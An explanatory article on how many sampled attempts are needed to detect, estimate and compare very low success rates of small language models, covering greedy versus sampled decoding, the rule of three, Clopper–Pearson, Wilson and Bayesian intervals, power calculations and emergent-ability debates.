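# How many samples it takes to detect rare successes in small language models

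## Success rates, attempts and scores of zero

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers test a model by giving it questions with known answers and reporting the share it gets right. Small models often score zero on hard tests. A model that scores zero may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed once in a thousand or a hundred thousand tries, which a test of a few hundred questions will usually miss. Fairly elementary statistics can show how many tries are needed to tell these two cases apart. This matters to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities gradually as they grow or all at once at some size.

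### From token probabilities to a success rate

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and a model typically has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), with the vocabulary cut down to four words, a model that has received "So long and thanks for" gives the next word a 44% probability of being "all", 33% "the", 15% "your" and 8% "that".

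In sampling, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes the probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drawing token by token produces each whole answer with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it.

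Each question has a success rate, usually written *p*, which is the chance that one sampled answer succeeds. It equals the total probability of all the answers the grader would accept. It has a definite value even if nobody has measured it, just as a bent coin has some chance of landing heads before anyone flips it. An attempt is one sampled answer, marked as a success or failure, and corresponds to one flip of the coin.

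Suppose a model is given an addition problem with a five-digit answer, where each digit is one token, and it gives the right digit a probability of 1/4 at each step. Under exact-match grading, an answer earns credit only if all five digits are right, so the model's success rate is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Picking digits at random would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. The model is therefore roughly a hundred times better than random guessing at this problem, but it would score zero on most tests.

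The success rate also depends on the settings of the sampling software. The most common setting is temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, the least likely token has a probability of about 0.1% at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2. If the right answer needs that token, the success rate changes with the token's probability even though the model stays the same. Another common setting discards all but the few most likely tokens at each step, which makes any correct answer that needs a discarded token impossible. Two models' success rates are therefore comparable only if both models ran under the same settings.

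If no tokens are discarded, the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so no success rate is exactly zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such a model would eventually solve any problem if it had unlimited attempts. This has little practical value, because the number of attempts needed can be enormous. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would produce one particular 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. Since *p* is never exactly zero for such a model, "the model has no ability at this task" has to mean something like "*p* is no higher than luck would make it".

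### Greedy decoding

Many tests use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step instead of sampling. In the example above, "So long and thanks for" would always continue with "all". Each question therefore has one fixed answer, which either passes or fails.

Greedy decoding is close to useless for detecting rare successes. In the earlier addition problem, the right digit has a probability of 25% at each step. If a wrong digit has a probability of 30% at even one step, the greedy answer contains that digit and fails every time. The problem then gets a score of zero whether the model's success rate under sampling is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

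Greedy decoding can also make a model look better than sampling does. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several models with greedy decoding and with sampling, drawing up to 128 sampled answers per question, and found that the greedy score usually exceeded the sampled average. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the smallest model they tested (half a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 31.7% with greedy decoding and 14.3% on average with sampling. On one problem, a larger model from the same series gave the right answer with greedy decoding but a wrong one in 89% of its 128 samples.

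Greedy decoding gives a model a score of 100% on a question when its most likely path is right, which overstates the true success rate, and 0% when that path is wrong, which understates it, if only slightly. On hard questions, a small model's most likely path is nearly always wrong. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes in success probability between model sizes are clear under sampling but nearly disappear when only greedy answers are scored. The paper is a polemic against deterministic decoding in general, but one can accept this finding without accepting the whole argument.

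Greedy runs sometimes differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they split up the work. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference swaps their order, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Such flips happen only where two tokens are nearly tied. They are not draws from the model's probabilities, so running a greedy test many times doesn't measure a success rate.

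### More questions, or more attempts at each question

Song and colleagues note that most evaluations use one answer per question, mainly because generating and grading answers costs money. A test of 100 questions then has 100 attempts. To get 10,000 attempts, an evaluator can write 9,900 more questions and sample one answer to each, or sample 100 answers to each of the original 100.

Making many attempts at a few questions is a different experiment from making one attempt at each of many, because questions differ in difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyses repeated sampling on the assumption that each question has its own success probability, and allows for some questions that a model never answers correctly, however many attempts it gets. Suppose a model's success rate, averaged over all questions of some kind, is 0.1%. It might have that rate on every question, or it might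 answer one question in a thousand correctly every time and the rest never. If a tester draws questions at random and takes one attempt at each, the two cases look the same. Repeated attempts at the same questions would distinguish them. But 10,000 attempts at a hundred questions don't show whether those hundred are typical, and the test will miss the few questions the model can answer if they are not among them.

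The type of task often determines whether to add more problems or more attempts at each one. A short script can generate any number of addition problems with answers. Programming exercises take people time to write and to grade reliably, and HumanEval, the coding test that Song and colleagues used, has 164 of them. With a fixed set like that, the only way to get more data is to repeat attempts at the same problems. These attempts have to be sampled, because greedy decoding would produce the same answer each time.

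### Resolution

The observed rate in a test is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. It is an estimate of the success rate, and it can take only certain values. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, explain this with a coin. After one flip, the observed share of heads is either 0 or 1. After two flips, it is 0, 0.5 or 1. After *F* flips, it is a multiple of 1/*F*, so *F* flips resolve the coin's probability only to 1/*F*.

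They borrow the word "resolution" from scientific instruments, where it means the smallest interval an instrument can measure. For a test with one answer per question, they set it at one divided by the number of questions. With repeated sampling, it becomes one divided by the total number of attempts, which is the smallest nonzero success rate the test can show. For example, if a coin lands heads once in 1,000 flips on average, a run of 100 flips cannot show a rate of 0.1%. Most runs will show 0%, some will show 1%, and very few will show 2%.

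Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems mostly harder than those in GSM8K. They took up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, about 1.28 million in all, and estimated the model's average success rate at 0.27%. With one attempt at each problem, the smallest possible score above zero would have been 1/128, or 0.78%, nearly three times that rate. The expected number of successes would have been about one third. About two in three such tests would give a score of zero, and the rest would give at least 0.78%, which is far too high.

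A test with 1,000 attempts can report a success rate as low as 0.1%, but that estimate is imprecise. A single success in 1,000 attempts is also quite likely if the model's true rate is 0.05% or 0.2%.

### Emergent abilities and the flat part of the chart

Scores of zero became important when researchers compared them across models of different sizes. They make these comparisons within a model family, a set of models of different sizes built and trained in the same way. The Pythia family, for instance, has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Comparisons across families are much harder to interpret. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, although two larger models from other families, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not.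 They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

Wei and colleagues gave the field its standard definition of an emergent ability, which is one that is "not present in smaller models" but appears in larger ones. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. Their survey collects dozens of examples, and the charts look much alike. They plot test score against the amount of computation used in training, with computation on a logarithmic scale and one point for each model. Scores stay at the level of random guessing up to some size, then climb steeply.

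The height of that flat stretch depends on the test. Guessing gets 25% on questions with four answer options, but almost nothing on arithmetic problems where the model has to write out the answer. One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 models stay close to zero while training computation grows by several orders of magnitude, and then the score jumps at the model with 13 billion parameters. For the LaMDA family, the jump comes at 68 billion. On a vertical axis that runs up to 100%, a rate of 0.1% looks the same as zero, even where the test was large enough to tell them apart.

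The words "not present" describe the models, but the chart shows only observed rates. Concluding from those rates that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the test included enough attempts, and scored them in such a way, that the ability would have shown up if it existed. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make steady small improvements look like emergence. They thought this an incomplete explanation at best, since similar jumps occur on tests where the model only has to choose among given options. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the jumps mainly to the choice of scoring rule and secondarily to tests with too few questions. When they generated additional arithmetic problems, every GPT-3-family model they tried scored above chance.

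Some scores stay at zero even after many attempts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues found that all eight Pythia models solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts at each. They guessed that the models had seen too little code in training. The result shows only that the success rates are too low to detect with 10,000 attempts per problem. Models can score zero because they cannot do the task, or because their success rates are rising but are still too low for the test to detect. So when a family's scores stay at zero and then rise, the zeros alone don't show which explanation fits the smaller models.

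## How many attempts it takes to measure one small success rate

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a low success rate when it comes from more attempts. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model with a 0.1% success rate, that chance is 90% with 100 attempts. It is still 37% with 1,000 attempts, which produce one success on average, and falls to 5% with 3,000.

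### The rule of three

A tester can also calculate how many attempts make a complete miss unlikely. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

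If a test ends with zero successes, solving the same equation for *p* gives the upper 95% limit on the success rate. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures in a row it is 0.1%, because a model with any higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the 3/*n* approximation the rule of three, and it is common in drug trials, where the rare event is a side effect.

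The limit is only an upper bound on the success rate. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 74% chance of scoring zero in 3,000, so a zero score hardly distinguishes it from a model that succeeds once in a billion. The 95% means that, over many tests, limits calculated this way lie at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. To claim that the success rate in one test has a 95% probability of lying below 3/*n*, we would need some assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

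The table gives the exact number of attempts for three success rates, along with the number that would produce 100 successes on average.

| Success rate | 50% chance of at least one success | 95% chance | 99% chance | 100 successes on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the success rate takes ten times as many attempts.

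### How many successes a precise estimate needs

A single success shows that the true rate is above zero, provided the grader made no mistake, but it gives a poor estimate of that rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 attempts will produce three successes on average. About 15% of such tests will produce exactly one success, giving an estimated rate of 0.03%, and about 8% will produce six or more, giving an estimate of at least 0.2%.

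The usual measure of this scatter is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true rate, *p*. For *n* independent attempts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error, √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is nearly one, so the relative error is about 1/√(*np*). Since *np* is the expected number of successes, the relative error depends almost entirely on that number, however rare the successes are.

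Four successes give a relative standard error of about 50%, 25 give 20%, and 100 give 10%. An estimate based on 100 successes in 10,000 attempts is therefore as precise, in relative terms, as one based on 100 successes in a million. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so an estimate of 0.1% based on 100 successes has an interval from roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. Narrowing the interval to within 10% of the estimate on each side takes about 384 successes.

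Relative error is the right measure here because the goal is to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 10,000. Absolute error makes estimates of small rates look more precise than they are. If a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, an estimate from 1,000 attempts has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself.

A tester rarely knows *p* beforehand and so can't calculate the right *n*. One solution is to choose a number of successes in advance and keep sampling until that many occur.

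### Intervals when successes are few

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. The standard error depends on the unknown true success rate, so the formula uses the observed rate instead. If the observed rate is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, 20 failures in a row would prove that the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show this zero-width interval occurring with real results from a 20-question test of tool use. They also show the interval extending beyond the possible range. In a large test, its lower end is negative when there are one, two or three successes.

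The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, is one of several better intervals. It uses exact binomial probabilities. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which the probability of getting at least as many successes as the test recorded is 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which the probability of getting no more than that many is 2.5%. With zero successes in *n* attempts, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), about 3.7/*n*. The rule of three gives a smaller upper end, 3/*n*, because it allows the whole 5% chance of error there, while the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.

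The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate in place of the observed one. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. Writing *r* for the observed rate and *z* for 1.96, its two ends are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With zero successes, this gives an interval from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or about 3.8/*n*.

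A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Unlike the other intervals, this one has a 95% probability of containing the rate, if one accepts the prior.

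Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the rate *p* that solves 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025, which is 0.0025%. The upper end is the rate at which the probability of zero or one success is 2.5%, which is 0.56%. The table compares the methods for this result and for zero successes.

| Method | 0 successes in 1,000 | 1 success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
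| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.018% to 0.56% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.0025% to 0.37% | 0.024% to 0.56% |

The three better methods agree closely on the upper end of the interval. After one success, their lower ends differ by a factor of nearly ten, a sign of how little we can learn about the rate from a single success. The Clopper–Pearson interval in that case runs from one success in 40,000 attempts to one in 180. The Bayesian interval excludes zero even when the model never succeeded, but only because it trims both ends of the distribution, so the exclusion is not evidence of ability. The choice of method no longer matters with 100 successes in 100,000 attempts, where all four give about 0.08% to 0.12%.

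### How the intervals perform in small tests

Bowyer and colleagues discuss small tests in general, which are becoming more common because good questions are expensive. They cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a benchmark of about 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

To compare the methods, they simulated tests with known success rates, drawing 100 rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 sets in all. They then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. This share, called the coverage, should be 95% for a 95% interval.

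The textbook 95% intervals were too narrow at every test size. With 100 questions, they contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage even in tiny tests. Clopper–Pearson intervals always reach their stated coverage but are often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

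Bowyer and colleagues found the shortfall from 95% to 92.5% in a simulation with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%. They repeated the simulation with other sets of rates, but the lowest set centred on about 17%. We can therefore infer little from their results about models that succeed once in a thousand attempts.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.1% and a test has 100 attempts. In 90.5% of such tests there are no successes, so the textbook interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore about 9.5%. With 1,000 attempts, coverage is still only 63%. The paper's subtitle warns against using the textbook interval with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but even 1,000 attempts are too few here. This is consistent with the paper, which doesn't name a size at which the method becomes safe because that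 depends on the situation. For rare successes, it depends mostly on how many successes the test records.

The recommended intervals have a milder problem at this rate. If a model with a true rate of 0.1% succeeds once in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval begins at 0.18% and the Bayesian one at 0.24%, so both exclude the true rate. Each includes it 90.5% of the time, against 99.5% for Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider, which makes them unattractive for ordinary scores, but the extra width is probably worth accepting when deciding whether a very low rate is above some threshold.

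All these calculations assume independent attempts. A test that repeats a few questions many times breaks this assumption if the results are meant to apply to similar questions, because attempts at the same question share its difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case, reading tests with several questions about each passage. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the grouping, had the wrong coverage, as did a textbook interval that adjusts for the grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the differences between passages had the right coverage at every test size.

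### Scores of zero on real tests

Bowyer and colleagues also calculated intervals for the 2025 AIME II, a mathematics competition paper with 15 questions. Fifteen questions give little information about low success rates. If a model fails them all, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 18%, and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 22%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 20% instead of 18% because it is slightly too high for small samples.) A model that solves one such problem in ten would fail all 15 about 21% of the time.

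A well-known score of zero comes from *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems and sorted them by difficulty using the rating system of Codeforces, a contest website. Problems rated above 3,000 are labeled Hard, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve. All 20 models in the launch results scored 0.0% on the Hard problems, and the researchers concluded that the models failed entirely at this level.

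The results table gives percentages without the number of problems behind them. In the Easy and Medium columns, the lowest score above zero is 1.4%, or 1/71, and every other score is also a multiple of 1/71 (the best Medium score, 53.5%, is 38/71), so each column probably covers 71 problems. The number of Hard problems can't be worked out this way, because a score of zero fits any number of problems. If there were also 71 Hard problems, one attempt at each would put the upper 95% limit on the success rate at about 4%. With only 15 problems, the limit would be 18%. The table reports 0.0%, but it would take about 3,000 attempts without a success to measure the rate to a tenth of a percentage point.

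Zheng and colleagues gave versions of OpenAI's o4-mini up to ten attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The score on Hard problems stayed at zero. Ten attempts at each of 71 problems would be 710 attempts and would lower the limit to about 0.4%, although only for the average rate on those problems. That is much better evidence of a low rate than the headline score. Zheng and colleagues stopped at three attempts per problem for the strongest version, partly because each pass through the test cost about $200.

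The models that all scored zero on Hard problems had scores ranging from 0% to 53.5% on Medium problems. Their true success rates on Hard problems probably differed too, but the test could not detect a difference.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's Hard problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to an unsigned reader comment under the article, that set had 15 Hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The commenter adds that the four previous leaders had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total.

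If those counts are right, 33% is a very rough estimate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 12% to 62% for 5 successes in 15 attempts, and 0.2% to 32% for 1 in 15. The earlier leaders' scattered successes are also consistent with each model being able to solve several of the problems, but only occasionally, though with four successes this is a guess. Judging whether GPT-5.2 was better than those models takes a separate calculation, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real.

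The 0% score at launch and the later 33% score come from different problems. The launch set ended in April 2025, and the benchmark has since added new sets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on training a language model, lists results for two of them, one with 166 problems from early 2025 and one with 167 from the following months, counting all difficulty levels. New contests can also be harder for models in ways that the ratings don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues found that three leading models did much worse in recent contests than in earlier ones, and suggested that problem setters may have begun to target the models' weaknesses to deter cheating. FRI cautions that scores on later sets may fall below 33%. So the two scores don't show how far the success rate rose on any fixed set of problems, or how low it was at launch.

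## How many attempts it takes to show improvement between models

Showing that one model succeeds more often than another takes far more attempts than showing that either can succeed at all, because both observed rates are uncertain. In the programming contest results above, GPT-5.2 reportedly solved five of 15 hard problems and each earlier leader solved one of 15. If GPT-5.2 and one of those leaders were equally good and had six successes between them in 30 independent attempts, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 17% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 was better than any particular predecessor.

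### False alarms and power

A comparison of two models can show a difference between equally good models or miss a real one. The false alarm rate is the probability of finding a difference when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of missing such a difference. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, attributes the gap between 5% and 20% to greater concern about false positives than about false negatives.

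Statistical power can only be calculated for a given size of difference and number of attempts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of detecting the preference, while a survey of 25 has about a 30% chance.

### The number of attempts for two models

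Suppose the weaker model has a success rate of *p* and the stronger model has a rate of *rp*, so that *r* = 2 means a doubling. If each model makes *n* attempts, the gap between their observed rates will average (*r* − 1)*p*, with a standard error of √([*p*(1 − *p*) + *rp*(1 − *rp*)]/*n*).

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short half the time. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true gap must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

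*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *rp*(1 − *rp*)] / ((*r* − 1)²*p*²),

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, up to rounding. When both rates are small, 1 − *p* and 1 − *rp* are almost one, and the formula shortens to

*n* ≈ 7.85(1 + *r*) / ((*r* − 1)²*p*).

The next table uses the full formula to show what it takes to detect a doubling.

| Success rates | Attempts per model | Expected successes, weaker model | Expected successes, stronger model |
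|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 20 | 39 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 | 47 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 | 24 | 47 |

The number of attempts needed grows more than a thousandfold down the table, but the expected number of successes hardly changes. As with a single rate, the result depends on the number of successes. Showing a doubling takes about 24 successes from the weaker model and 47 from the stronger one, however rare successes are.

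Smaller improvements take many more attempts to detect. If one model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts and a stronger one succeeds 20% more often, each needs about 430,000 attempts, with about 430 successes expected from the weaker model and 520 from the stronger. This gap is a fifth as large as when the success rate doubles, and the required number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the gap, which alone would multiply it by 25. The actual factor is about 18 because the stronger model's count varies less at a success rate of 0.12% than at 0.2%.

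Higher power also requires more attempts. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* lists constants of 10.51 for 90% power and 12.99 for 95%, compared with 7.85 for 80%. Detecting an improvement from 0.1% to 0.2% would then take about 31,500 attempts per model at 90% power, or 38,900 at 95%. The same constants apply when each sample is a complete run of a test. In the power analysis in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a two-point improvement between AI agents takes nine runs per agent at 80% power and 15 at 95%, assuming a typical run-to-run spread of 1.5 percentage points.

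Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general formula for comparing two models that answer the same questions. It subtracts the variation that the models share because some questions are easier than others. His worked example needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. This is reasonable for ordinary scores, but with one attempt at each of 1,000 questions, a model with a 0.1% success rate has an 80% chance of scoring significantly worse than another only if the other's rate is about 1%. Subtracting the shared variation would barely help if every question had a success rate near 0.1%, since nearly all the variation would then come from chance in individual attempts. It can help more when questions differ greatly in difficulty, which also affects how best to divide attempts among them.

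### Comparisons with few successes

The formulas above assume the observed gap follows a bell curve. Gan gives the usual condition for this, at least five expected successes and five expected failures in each group, and recommends exact tests below it. When successes are rare and both models get the same number of attempts, an exact test can treat each success as a coin toss, equally likely to come from either model if the two are equally good. Five successes to none then has a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Six to none has a probability of 3.1%, which is significant. The stronger model therefore needs at least six successes if the weaker one has none, eight if it has one, and ten if it has two.

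*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a looser standard can indicate improvement in a model that has not changed. The paper studies whether further training lets Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, solve new problems. One published rule counts a problem as newly solvable if the model had no successes on it before training and at least one afterwards. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to a model they tested twice, with no training in between, on 60 competition mathematics problems with 128 attempts per problem each time. The model had no successes on 25 problems in the first test, and exactly one success on seven of those in the second. The rule therefore counted those seven problems, or 28% of the 25, as newly solvable.

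When problems are selected because a model scored zero on them, the model is likely to appear to improve on a second test even without training, because it was unlucky on some of them the first time. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, an average of 17.6% of the selected problems had at least one success on the second test. Requiring two successes reduced this share to 5.8%, and requiring five reduced it to 0.3%.

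Xu and colleagues pooled eleven tests of the untrained model, giving a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem, and used an exact test to compare it with the trained model's 128 attempts. A larger baseline makes each new success stronger evidence of improvement. If training changed nothing, a given success has a 1 in 12 chance of falling among the 128 new attempts out of 1,536 in total. If there are two successes, the chance that both fall among the new attempts is about 1 in 144. Xu and colleagues also held out each of the eleven tests in turn and treated it as the "trained" model. The procedure, which also corrects for testing many problems at once, produced no false alarms.

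Card and colleagues point out that small tests also exaggerate the differences they do detect. Suppose two models have success rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, and each gets 3,000 attempts, which by the rule of three is enough to make it unlikely that the weaker model never succeeds. The expected numbers of successes are three and six. Under the exact version of my formula above, a significant result requires counts such as one and eight, two and ten, or three and twelve, and the chance of a significant result is only about 9%. Nearly every significant result would therefore suggest at least a threefold improvement, although the true improvement is twofold. If researchers published only significant comparisons, no published estimate of this difference would be accurate.

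### A trend across several models

Comparing neighbouring models in a family one pair at a time wastes information if the success rate rises steadily with size. A regression uses all the models at once. The simplest version assumes that the logarithm of the success rate is a straight-line function of the logarithm of model size:

ln *pᵢ* = *a* + *b* ln *Nᵢ*,

where *Nᵢ* is the number of parameters in model *i*. The slope *b* is an exponent. If *b* = 1, doubling a model's size doubles its success rate, and if *b* = 0, size makes no difference.

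The number of successes *sᵢ* in *nᵢ* attempts follows a binomial distribution. For rare successes, this is almost the same as a Poisson distribution with mean *μᵢ* = *nᵢpᵢ*, the expected number of successes. The regression chooses *a* and *b* to make the observed counts as probable as possible, which means maximising the log-likelihood

Σ (*sᵢ* ln *μᵢ* − *μᵢ*),

apart from terms that don't depend on *a* or *b*.

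The precision of the slope follows from the curvature of this function at its peak. *Optimal Designs for Poisson Count Data with Gamma Block Effects* (2018) gives the general expression, in which each setting's weight is its share of the observations times its expected count. For a line with one slope, the variance of *b* is approximately

1 / Σ *μᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²,

where *xᵢ* = ln *Nᵢ* and *x̄* is the average of the *xᵢ*, weighted by expected successes. Each model thus contributes in proportion to its expected successes, multiplied by the square of its distance from the weighted centre.

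In this example, a family has five models, each four times as large as the one before, and their success rates are proportional to size (*b* = 1). Each model gets 2,000 attempts, for 10,000 in all. The last column of the table gives the number of attempts that would produce 25 successes on average.

| Parameters | Success rate | Expected successes in 2,000 attempts | Share of total weight | Attempts for 25 expected successes |
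|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.3% | 250,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 0.8 | 1.2% | 62,500 |
| 400 million | 0.16% | 3.2 | 4.7% | 15,625 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.64% | 12.8 | 18.8% | 3,906 |
| 6.4 billion | 2.56% | 51.2 | 75.1% | 977 |

With equal attempts, the largest model has three quarters of the weight and the two smallest have 1.5% between them. The slope is still estimated fairly precisely, with a standard error of 0.13, so a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.74 to 1.26. The smallest model supplies about 9% of the information on the slope because it lies so far from the weighted centre. But its low count can support the slope only if the straight line holds down to the smallest model, and 2,000 attempts are too few to check that. The line predicts an average of one success from the two smallest models together, so even if it were right, both would score zero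 37% of the time, just as they always would if they had no ability at all.

If the number of attempts on each model is proportional to 1/*p*, every model has the same expected number of successes and therefore the same weight. In the example, 25 successes per model takes about 333,000 attempts, three quarters of them on the smallest model. With that many attempts, the test could easily distinguish a smallest model that falls on the line from one that never succeeds. Sampling each model until it has 25 successes divides the attempts in roughly the same way.

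The equal weights make the slope less precise. Dividing the same 333,000 attempts equally among the five models would give the slope a standard error of 0.023 instead of 0.046. For the slope alone, the best plan tests only two of the five models. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) reports a theorem on Poisson regression under which the most informative designs use only as many settings as the regression has coefficients, here two. By the variance formula above, the most precise slope from 10,000 attempts in the example comes from giving 8,000 to the 400-million-parameter model and 2,000 to the largest.

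That plan would be a poor way to investigate emergent abilities, because its efficiency depends on assuming that the straight line continues below 400 million parameters, which is the point in dispute. I would spend most of the attempts on the smallest models if the aim is to check the trend there, and on larger ones if the trend is already established and only its steepness is in doubt.

More attempts can't fix every source of error. *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data* (2016) warns that Poisson regression produces too many false alarms when counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. This happens if the models don't lie exactly on the line, for example because of chance events in training. Xu and colleagues trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 percentage points. Unlimited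 attempts at each model would measure such deviations exactly but wouldn't remove them. Only more models, or more training runs at each model size, would show how large the deviations usually are.

Model families often have too few members to establish a trend. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a correlation across six models and found −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. According to its power analysis, detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models. A steep trend takes fewer models to detect because its correlation is much closer to one, but with only five or six models, scatter can easily hide a moderate trend.

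### Zeros in a log-log fit

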